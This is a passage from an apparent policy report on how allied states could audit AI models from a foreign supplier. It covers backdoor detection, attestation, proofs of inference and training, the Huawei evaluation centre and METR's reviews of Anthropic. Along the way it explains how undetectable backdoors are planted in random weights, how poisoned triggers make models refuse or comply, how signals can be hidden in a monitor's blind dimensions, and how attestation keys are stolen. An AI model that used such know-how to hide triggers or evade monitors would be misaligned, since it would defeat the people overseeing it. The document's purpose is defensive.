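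A trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier so that a tester with black-box access, who can only try inputs, cannot detect it. The trainer adds a component that changes the answer when part of the input is a valid digital signature. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else will find one by testing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on that assumption. A tester with the weights might notice the extra component, but still could not find an input that triggers it.

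A tester with white-box access sees all the weights and the training data. Here the proof covers much simpler networks, with one hidden layer of random weights. One type gives the answer

sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

The trainer draws the numbers *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random, and training adjusts only the *wᵢ*. A dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution, which contains a hidden direction. Adding the key to an input moves every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this changes the sign of every term and so of the answer. Distinguishing the dishonest trainer's numbers from honestly drawn ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build codes that should resist quantum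 computers. The paper gives a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

The white-box proof does not cover the sorting model, because a language model has dozens of layers and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive normal training. But the proof does rule out a scanner that catches every backdoor in every kind of network. It also means that an honest supplier cannot always prove its innocence by handing over the weights and data. Someone would also have to vouch for the random numbers, for instance by having several parties generate them jointly.

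### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a trainer who controls the random numbers, but a foreign adversary who plants text on the web has much less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. If those examples are enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The defender could reconstruct the rules that the attacker could install, and neither succeeded with harder rules.

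Kaneko's proof requires the defender to have the weights and a supply of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Those inputs would normally come from an incident, so the proof does not help an ally discover a backdoor. It could help afterwards, when the intelligence service has collected enough messages that the model wrongly ranked low and wants to find the rest. The proof does not cover a backdoor that an insider writes directly into the weights.

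An ally can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for some secret pairs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The *u* cancels out, and the program never receives the original pair. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and doing so doesn't require access to the weights.

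Splitting an input into random-looking inputs and combining the answers depends on the mathematical structure of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works where the correct answers follow fairly simple functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows how to split an intelligence report into random-looking texts whose rankings combine to give the ranking of the original.

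A supplier can also build a model so that one kind of backdoor cannot exist, and prove it. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for adapters. Suppose the ally runs a monitor, much like a probe, on the model's internal activity. The monitor multiplies the activity *x* by a fixed table of numbers *M*, so it cannot detect any change that *M* turns into zero. In GPT-2, a small older model, one such monitor could not detect changes in 640 of the activity's 768 dimensions. An attacker can put a signal in those dimensions, but honest adapters also use them heavily, so activity there is not evidence of a backdoor.

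An adapter normally multiplies *x* by two tables, *A* and then *B*. ServeGuard requires the supplier to build *A* as *CM*, where *C* is a third table. If *Mx* is zero, *BAx* = *BCMx* is zero too, so the adapter cannot respond to anything the monitor cannot detect. The supplier then gives the ally a zero-knowledge proof that *A* has this form, without revealing *A*. For all 12 layers of GPT-2, the proof took about nine minutes to produce and four seconds to check. On another small model, adapters built this way kept 98 to 99 per cent of the benefit of ordinary ones.

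The guarantee is much narrower than "no backdoor". A signal that the monitor can see may still get through if nobody recognises it, and the proof covers only one of the ways an adapter can change a model. The underlying model also has to be public, and the proof does not cover anything already hidden in it. ServeGuard could suit an ally that buys a French company's adapter for an open-weight model, but it would not help with a closed American model because the supplier would first have to publish the weights it wants to protect.

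### A small team with a full copy

A mid-sized state might be able to spare three or four engineers for this work. Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for auditing models significantly underdeveloped, so the team should start with those that take the least effort. It could run a scanner like Microsoft's when a model arrives. When it replays old reports through an update, it could check the probability of each priority as well as the final ranking, and then compare the new weights with the old ones. Probes could score live reports every day. The team should probably leave concept extraction to a larger laboratory, and use it only when another method has pointed to something specific.

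The team also needs to know how often its tools fail. It could plant its own backdoors in spare copies of the model, for example one that makes the model give a low rank to any report naming a certain port, and have a colleague who does not know the triggers look for them. If the colleague finds only two out of ten, the ministry will know that a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors. The team would need weights it can change, which rules out a sealed copy, and enough computing power to retrain the model. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 small models on one workstation in under two days, but a leading model would need far more hardware.

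Sharing the weights is riskier for the supplier than for the ally. The weights could be stolen, and the tools that help an examiner also help anyone who wants to misuse the model, since someone who can find the internal pattern behind refusals can switch it off. A false alarm could also damage the supplier's reputation, and the supplier might have to reveal more about its training to disprove it.

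The supplier could treat the weights like its most sensitive records and let the ally's engineers run their tools on them only at the supplier's premises. But the engineers would then need a way to check that the file they examined is the one their ministry uses.

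## Can an ally confirm where a model came from and which version is running?

Engineers who examine a model at the supplier's offices cannot tell from that alone which model their ministry is using at home. Britain's Huawei evaluation centre also had this problem with ordinary software.

A supplier might claim that a model file is the one the engineers tested, that it is the one now running, and that it came from the data and training the supplier declared. An ally with a copy of the weights can check the first claim within an hour. Tools for checking the second are good but imperfect, and tools for checking the third are still mostly experimental.

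### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one of its billions of weights gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The engineers can write down the fingerprint of the file they examined, and the ministry can calculate the fingerprint of its own copy. If the fingerprints match, the files are identical.

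A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The supplier signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Someone who swapped the file on its way to the ally could not sign the replacement without that secret key. But a signature is only as secure as the hash function used to make the fingerprint. In February 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check the signatures on their internal code, which made it possible to load malicious code.

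Neither a fingerprint nor a signature is evidence that a model behaves well. If an insider planted a backdoor before the company signed the weights, the signature is still valid. A matching fingerprint means only that the engineers' test results also apply to the ministry's copy, which would have any flaws the tests missed. The ministry should also take fingerprints of the standing instructions, the filters and the software that runs the model, because a change to any of these could affect how the model ranks reports.

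An ally using a hosted service or a sealed copy cannot read the weights, so it cannot calculate their fingerprint. Even a certificate for the delivered file does not cover what a server loads later, as Dahlem and Vieira say of their own system.

### Reports from secure hardware

Some processors can report which software they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key. When a protected virtual machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cyber security agency, the report also gives the processor model, the firmware version and an identifier unique to that processor. The ally checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

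*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA's AI chips. Each part produces its own report, and the AI chips release the session keys only after the reports pass the checks. The reports cover the software present at launch, but the weights may load afterwards, so the ally also needs that software to check the weights' fingerprint and reject any file that doesn't match.

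Attestation no longer has to slow a model down much. Asad and Grunseid measured a speed loss of about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured server, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Training was 10 to 13 per cent slower. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a newer type of server lost 13 to 27 per cent of its speed before any fixes, and that changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test.

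Security is the harder problem. Yin and Wang found that, on these newer servers, the evidence available to a customer does not cover the software that manages the connections between AI chips. A leading model runs on many chips at once, so an ally could verify every one and still not know exactly how the chips were connected.

Someone with physical access to a server can steal secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology did this by placing a device between a processor and its memory. The attack, called TEE.fail, works on Intel and AMD processors and also undermines NVIDIA's protections. Unmitigated Risk puts the cost of the device at about $1,000, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

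This attack threatens whichever side does not have the machine. A supplier running the model in its own data centre could forge the reports that the ally relies on. An ally running a sealed copy in its own bunker could defeat the protections that keep the weights secret, which gives the supplier one more reason to be careful about where it sends sealed copies.

A remote ally also has to know that the verified machine is the one receiving its data. SC Media UK describes an attack in which a customer verifies a genuine server but sends its encrypted data to a malicious one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

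### American chips, American certificates

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and each vouches for its own hardware. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre points out that, in practice, users of this technology have to trust the hardware supplier. An ally that uses attestation to check an American AI company is therefore relying on another American company under the same government.

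Independent certification would help, but ANSSI says the technology still lacks security certifications. It still considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, has looked at how customers could rely less on the processor maker by adding a second source of trust, partly under their own control. This second source could not make up for a flaw that the manufacturer had built into the chip.

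The customer may also have to trust the cloud company. Sardar (2025) compared the three largest American providers and found that only Amazon used start-up firmware that outsiders could read and rebuild. Microsoft's and Google's firmware could contain a backdoor that customers could not find.

Attestation thus guards well against a dishonest administrator who cannot tamper with the hardware, but poorly against the US government. There seems to be no public case of the US government making a chip company sign a false report. Still, an ally worried about that possibility would want a method that does not depend on US chip makers.

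### Comparing the answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which examines only the text that the model produces. It is meant to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The checker sends 200 requests, then uses its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model would be to produce each answer.

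For each token *t* in an answer, the checker calculates the surprise *sₜ*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the advertised model gave that token. It also calculates the average surprise *Hₜ* and the variance *σₜ²* that it would expect if the advertised model had written the answer. The score for the whole answer is

*z* = Σ(*sₜ* − *Hₜ*) / √(Σ*σₜ²*).

Genuine answers should score close to zero. Honest companies use different randomness settings, so the checker first finds the setting that brings the whole batch's scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest variation would explain.

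Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest services, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. When they replaced one answer in ten with another model's, the method raised an alarm at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Each check cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one AI chip.

The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. It almost never detected this substitute in long answers, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of them. This result is the most relevant to allies, who are more likely to receive a slightly different version of the model they tested than a rival's cheap model. A new version whose only change was a backdoor could also go undetected.

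The checker also needs the advertised model's weights, so an ally that uses a closed model on the supplier's servers cannot run this check. That ally could compare new answers with its own log of old ones, but two existing methods that compare samples of answers detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions in the same study. A complete change of model should be easier to detect.

### Proving the calculation

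A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular set of weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties the supplier to those weights and lets it prove facts about them later. When the model answers, the supplier writes the calculation as a long list of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. The ally can check the proof in seconds or less. The guarantee depends on mathematics, so the ally does not have to trust the maker of the supplier's chips.

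The proof is slow to produce because it has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. One system reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) takes almost 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, processed a text of 2,048 tokens. If the mid-sized state's 5,000 daily documents were about that long, the supplier would need roughly 50 AI chips working around the clock to prove that the model had processed them, and more to prove the summaries.

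Proofs may be getting faster to produce. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single chip, enough to prove a two-line summary in a few seconds. Xia and colleagues caution that the systems use different security levels and settings, so their speeds can't be compared directly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a lighter method, which opens only the values along a path through the network. Its steps take milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, its proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and presumably gives less assurance because it covers less of the calculation.

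An ally needs proofs of only some answers. After receiving each day's rankings, it could pick 50 reports at random and ask the supplier to prove those. If the supplier had used a different model for a tenth of the reports, the chance that all 50 came from the right model would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With the slower system, 50 proofs would take one chip about half a day.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) warns that some proofs show only that a set of weights exists that could have produced the answer, not that the declared model produced it. In *NanoZK* (2026), the user avoids this problem by checking the proof against a commitment to the declared model. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model's numbers to a simpler format before the calculation, so the ally should test the converted version rather than the original.

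### The seeds behind America's elliptic curves

Proving which weights produced an answer doesn't establish where those weights came from. Cryptographers argued for decades about where some much smaller numbers came from.

In 2000 NIST, the US standards agency, adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. The best-known ones have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a large prime number. Almost any *b* should give a secure curve, but someone who secretly knew of a rare weak type could choose *b* to get one. The standard therefore used the hash of another number, called a seed, to produce *b*. This prevented anyone from choosing *b* directly, but not from trying a great many seeds until one gave a weak curve.

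The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, supplied the seeds without explanation. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. When a cryptographer asked in 2014, Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled making the seeds by hashing a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him suggesting it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details, and years of guessing failed to find the sentence.

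In October 2026 Anthropic's team, using its Claude model, traced the seeds of the standard NIST elliptic curves to drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. The seeds had not been made from a sentence. Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, and he wrote his own program to check it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). He started the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, tested each output in turn, and found that the 1,842nd was the seed of P-256, one of those curves.

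This leaves far less room for cheating. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The attack critics had described needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. The procedure also produces about as many valid seeds that the NSA did not publish as seeds that it did, and Valsorda found no good explanation for that.

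Researchers had found no weakness in the curves in more than 25 years of study, and most specialists trusted them, but according to Cook, suspicion still held back their adoption. A written procedure in 2000 would have let anyone settle the matter in an afternoon. Solinas's account was apparently honest but wrong, which is a reason for suppliers to keep records at the time instead of relying on their engineers' memories.

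An AI supplier can easily make part of a model's origin reproducible by using a published program to generate the random numbers that training starts from, with a seed to which several parties have contributed. That would leave the supplier almost no opportunity to plant the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in such numbers. The finished weights are harder to reproduce, because nobody can repeat the whole training run as easily as Valsorda repeated the NSA's search.

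### Re-running selected steps

A supplier can keep a record of its training that others can partly check. For each step, it can log the batch of data, the order of the examples, the settings and the weights before and after. If it also sends fingerprints of these records to an outside body as training proceeds, it cannot change them later without detection. The fingerprints do not prove that the original records were true, so somebody has to repeat some of the training to check them.

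Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps. It works as follows.

1. The checker receives the weights before a step, the weights that the trainer reports after it, and the recipe: the exact batch of data, the settings, the random seeds, and details of the hardware and software.
2. The checker freezes the model's earlier layers and repeats the step for only the last layer, or the last few.
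3. The checker measures the distance between its own new weights and the trainer's, by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. If the distance is above a set threshold, the checker rejects the step.

Freezing the earlier layers is safe for a single step, because the update to the last layer depends on the old weights and the data, which are the same for trainer and checker. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the checker's stay frozen, so even an honest trainer's weights drift from the checker's.

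Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to use clean data but secretly added examples with a trigger that made the model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. For three of the models, checking only the last layer revealed the deception when about 10 per cent of a batch was poisoned. For the fourth, a Llama model, the distance rose clearly only at 50 per cent. This miss is serious because poisoning 10 per cent of one batch made the Llama model refuse 56 per cent of harmless requests that contained the trigger, the highest rate of the four. Checking a few more layers largely fixed the detection problem. The method also caught trainers who added up to three extra poisoned steps.

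The threshold is necessary because two machines running the same model rarely get exactly the same result. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of additions in parallel, and different chips or software may order them differently. A fingerprint is useless for this comparison because a difference in the last digit of one number changes it completely.

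Seddik and colleagues set the threshold by repeating honest training and seeing how much the results vary. They assume that the trainer and the checker have identical hardware. A looser threshold would allow for different machines, but would give a dishonest trainer more room to hide a small change. Seddik and colleagues did not test batches with less than 10 per cent poison. An attacker who spread the 250 documents from Souly's experiments over many large batches would keep the share of poison in each far below that level.

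Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. At that speed, checking every step of a model that cost $300 million to train would still cost about $100 million. Checking a random 1 per cent would cost about $1 million. If 250 steps were poisoned and each one was detectable, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With only ten poisoned steps, it would fall to about 10 per cent. The checker also needs the weights from just before and just after each chosen step, so either it has to choose the steps during training or the supplier has to store an enormous number of copies. By the time an ally buys a finished model, it is usually too late to run this check.

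Even a perfect check of this kind detects only false records. If the declared data included web pages that an adversary had poisoned to plant a backdoor, the checker's weights would match the trainer's, and the model would pass with the backdoor intact.

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training too, but they are too slow to be practical for a whole model. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of training an adapter takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes another kind of proof that needs much less computation, because the amount does not grow with the number of training steps. But it proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and a model with a backdoor could also reach that score.

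The mid-sized state could make better use of these methods when the supplier adapts a model for it, for example by training it further on the adversary's language. This might take a thousand steps, and the state could have an engineer present to repeat many of them. Proof-of-Training-Steps would not work well if the supplier trained an adapter, because an adapter usually doesn't change the last layer. Proving all thousand steps in zero knowledge would take one chip roughly one and a half to three days for a model of the sizes tested. The proof can also keep the training data secret, which suits the supplier, but the state could not then search the data for poison.

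## Could allies evaluate a shared model together?

Ten allies that use the same model could test it together and share the cost, instead of each sending its own engineers to the supplier. Pooled tests would also give stronger evidence. If each ally contributed 3,000 old reports with known answers and the model made no serious error on any of them, the upper limit on its error rate under the 3/*n* rule would be 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1. But that limit would apply only to the ten allies' reports taken together. For reports in the mid-sized state's own language, the limit would still be 0.1 per cent unless other allies had tested that language too.

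### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The closest working precedent is a British centre for evaluating equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company and so a supplier from outside the alliance. Huawei sold equipment to many of Britain's telephone and broadband networks. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to check that equipment for security flaws. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for it. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that this amounted to self-policing, and the government set up an oversight board in early 2014.

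The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* describes how the arrangement worked. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The evaluation centre's 38 staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and found no major concerns.

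British security officials and Huawei's head office both approved the building, and Huawei was willing to keep all its source code there. Britain therefore got fuller access to code from a Chinese company than from Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Huawei had more reason to agree than the American companies did, because British networks could have bought from Ericsson or Nokia instead.

In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to the network operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords, and some serious ones remained from earlier versions. The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. The NCSC blamed poor engineering for the defects and did not think the Chinese state had caused them. All the board's members, including the Huawei executive, agreed to the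 report.

The centre was much better at finding problems than at getting Huawei to fix them. British officials first demanded that Huawei keep proper control of its software versions in 2010. Huawei rejected a 2016 report in which the centre described many faults, and the board's 2019 report confirmed that those faults remained across the company's products. By then Huawei had offered to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but had not specified how. The board's 2020 report revealed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

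### Matching the source code to the product

The engineers in Banbury read source code, but the networks ran binaries, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. A clean review would not have shown that a product was safe if Huawei had built it from different code. The centre therefore tried to build the products itself and check whether its binaries were equivalent to the ones Huawei shipped from China.

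A well-run software company can normally make this check easily. Huawei could not, because some of its tools gave different results from the same code, its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and components with identical version labels differed. Huawei submitted four products for a trial. Engineers managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software that the British networks did not have. The NCSC and the centre decided it would be better to redesign Huawei's build process from scratch. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) later reported progress on equivalence but no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality during 2020.

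A joint evaluator with access to a model's weights could send every ally the fingerprint of the file it had tested, making it easier for them to check that they had the same file. Rebuilding the weights from the training data would be far harder than rebuilding Huawei's binaries. Even a match would be no assurance of quality or security, as the board in Banbury warned about Huawei's binaries.

Britain's decisions about Huawei depended on more than the centre's findings. The government knew about the defects when it decided in January 2020 to let the company supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G mobile networks. In May the United States barred Huawei from using chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and that they could not be confident of managing the risk.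 In July the government banned operators from buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year, and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. By then Washington had spent more than a year urging Britain to exclude Huawei.

The board had given a technical reason for such caution in 2019. Its limited assurance depended on British engineers knowing the defects in the existing equipment fairly well, and they did not know new products as well. In this case, though, the products were new because of the American order.

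### Who tests AI models now

Civilian institutes do most of the official testing of AI models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An international network of such institutes has also run several joint exercises. In one, published in 2025, members tested two openly available models in ten languages and found that the safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. Members did not have to negotiate access to those models, and their main purpose was to agree on testing methods.

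Armed forces have also tested AI together, but mostly on different kinds of model. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence partnership, used a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to detect and track targets in southern England. They exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying. Later that year, in Australia, they tested how robotic vehicles performed under jamming and laser attacks. These trials involved military models, but the governments could change those models themselves, which an ally cannot do with a sealed copy of Gemini.

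NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 and asked it to write a certification standard. The alliance's 2024 strategy called for a shared network for testing AI. There is no public sign that NATO has tested a leading company's model on behalf of its members. The civilian institutes' published tests are not a substitute, because a defence ministry would run the model with its own instructions, filters and secret documents.

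In 2026 the institutes' access began to look less secure. The White House asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The request lasted only about a month, but it showed that the institute tests American models with Washington's permission. In *USA*, a written answer of 3 December (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the British government said that the institute still tests the most capable models before deployment. The institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Common standards would make joint testing easier, since two institutes can compare their results only if they run a test in the same way.

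### What METR could see and what it could publish

Private evaluators gained much deeper access in 2026. METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began the year with a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is evidence that competing companies will give the same reviewer access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

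*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms. The METR reviewers saw Anthropic's full internal report but none of the underlying systems, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

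The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. This is a good argument for privileged access and a reason for allies to be wary of relying on a supplier's public safety report.

Anthropic could have vetoed or cut this review, but it removed nothing. METR's next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and read internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified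 tasks about twice as fast as before. This time, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster.

METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They still have to rely on METR's judgment and independence. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during the process, which they declined. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

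METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In an earlier review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that a risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

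An allied parliament has already asked to see what Anthropic removed. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the unredacted study on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title that day, replied that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

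Byrne's distinction is sound, and Brundage and colleagues' proposal for reading sensitive records on site depends on it too. Anthropic could reasonably worry that thirty other parliaments would make the same request. A joint evaluator would let a few cleared people read the material for all the parliaments.

METR was not trying to answer the questions an ally cares about most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, devotes less than a page to the claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, according to its contents list. This category presumably includes backdoors and secret loyalties, and an ally would want a joint evaluator to spend most of its time on it.

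### Choosing tests, checking updates and blocking a release

In Banbury, the network operators, the NCSC and the centre drew up each year's programme together so that no operator could dominate it. A senior NCSC official then approved it. Allies could agree on a common set of tests in much the same way. If the supplier state chose them all, it might leave out tests for loyalty to itself. Each state could also add private tests in its own language and on its own laws, such as one for whether the model suggests requesting cluster shells. The supplier should know the subjects of the tests but not the questions.

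The NCSC wanted the centre to examine every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, and on average the centre managed it. AI models change much faster. If a joint evaluator covered five models that were each updated monthly, it would have 60 versions to check a year. METR spent eleven weeks on a single question at Anthropic, and two monthly updates would arrive in that time. The evaluator could run its full set of tests automatically on each update and have people investigate only the results that had changed. It could reserve thorough study of the weights for entirely new models.

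This would work only if the old version stayed in use until the results came in. An ally with a disconnected copy can wait before installing an update. An ally with a hosted service would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep the old version running.

The Huawei board advised the national security adviser but could not block a product, a decision left to ministers. A joint evaluator should probably have no more power than that. NATO decides by consensus, so if a model needed NATO's approval, one government with an unrelated grievance could keep it from all the others. Each state can decide for its own forces and write into its contract that it will not pay for a version that fails the evaluation.

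The supplier should not be able to veto the findings either. It should have a fixed time to correct errors and ask for its secrets to be removed from anything the evaluator publishes, but the states that use the model should still get the full conclusion. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review and did not use it. If it had, an ally might never have known the review existed.

### When a list of weaknesses helps an attacker

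The NCSC warned that an attacker who knew about the flaws in Huawei's equipment and had enough access to exploit them might be able to stop part of a network from working. The HCSEC Oversight Board still published its whole analysis, with no confidential annex. It could do this because an attacker who knows only the type of flaw, such as a memory error, doesn't know where to find one in millions of lines of code.

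A general description of an AI model's weakness may be enough for an attacker to exploit it. Suppose the evaluator told every government in NATO that the sorting model gives a low rank to reports about fishing boats near seabed cables. If one official leaked this, Russia would know what kind of boat to use. The weakness might also last longer than a software flaw, because the supplier might have to retrain the model and the evaluator would have to test it again.

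The evaluator could limit the damage from a leak by giving different people different amounts of detail. Analysts in every state that uses the model need a warning they can act on, but it can be broad. A warning to read all maritime reports themselves until further notice would give them more to read, but would reveal much less if it leaked. The supplier's engineers need the full details to repair the fault. The evaluator could share those details with other governments once the repaired version was in use.

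If a backdoor seems to serve the company or the supplier state, the evaluator should tell the affected allies before it tells the supplier. It should also keep its own copy of the weights and test results, so that nobody can quietly replace the evidence.

A leak is more likely in a larger group, and NATO has 32 members while AUKUS has three. A mid-sized state outside the closest intelligence partnerships might therefore receive only the broad warnings and have to trust others about the rest. It could improve its position by sending an engineer to work at the evaluator, even if that engineer could not report everything back.

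### Whom should the evaluator answer to?

The American agency that Rasser proposes would review models from every leading developer in the same way. It would have safeguards against capture, meaning control by the companies it reviews or by whoever is in office. Rasser argues that capture is more likely without such an agency, though critics may say that any such agency will be captured. Rasser's example is from June, when an unvalidated claim by one company led the government to shut down another company's models.

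He also wants a path towards mutual recognition, in which allied governments would accept one another's reviews without repeating them. About 30 countries already do this with security certificates for ordinary IT products, under the Common Criteria arrangement. But automatic recognition covers only fairly basic levels of scrutiny, and governments may be just as reluctant to accept foreign certificates for AI models that handle their secrets. Recognition would be most useful to an ally if it worked in both directions, so that a fault found in Warsaw or Tallinn obliged the American agency to investigate.

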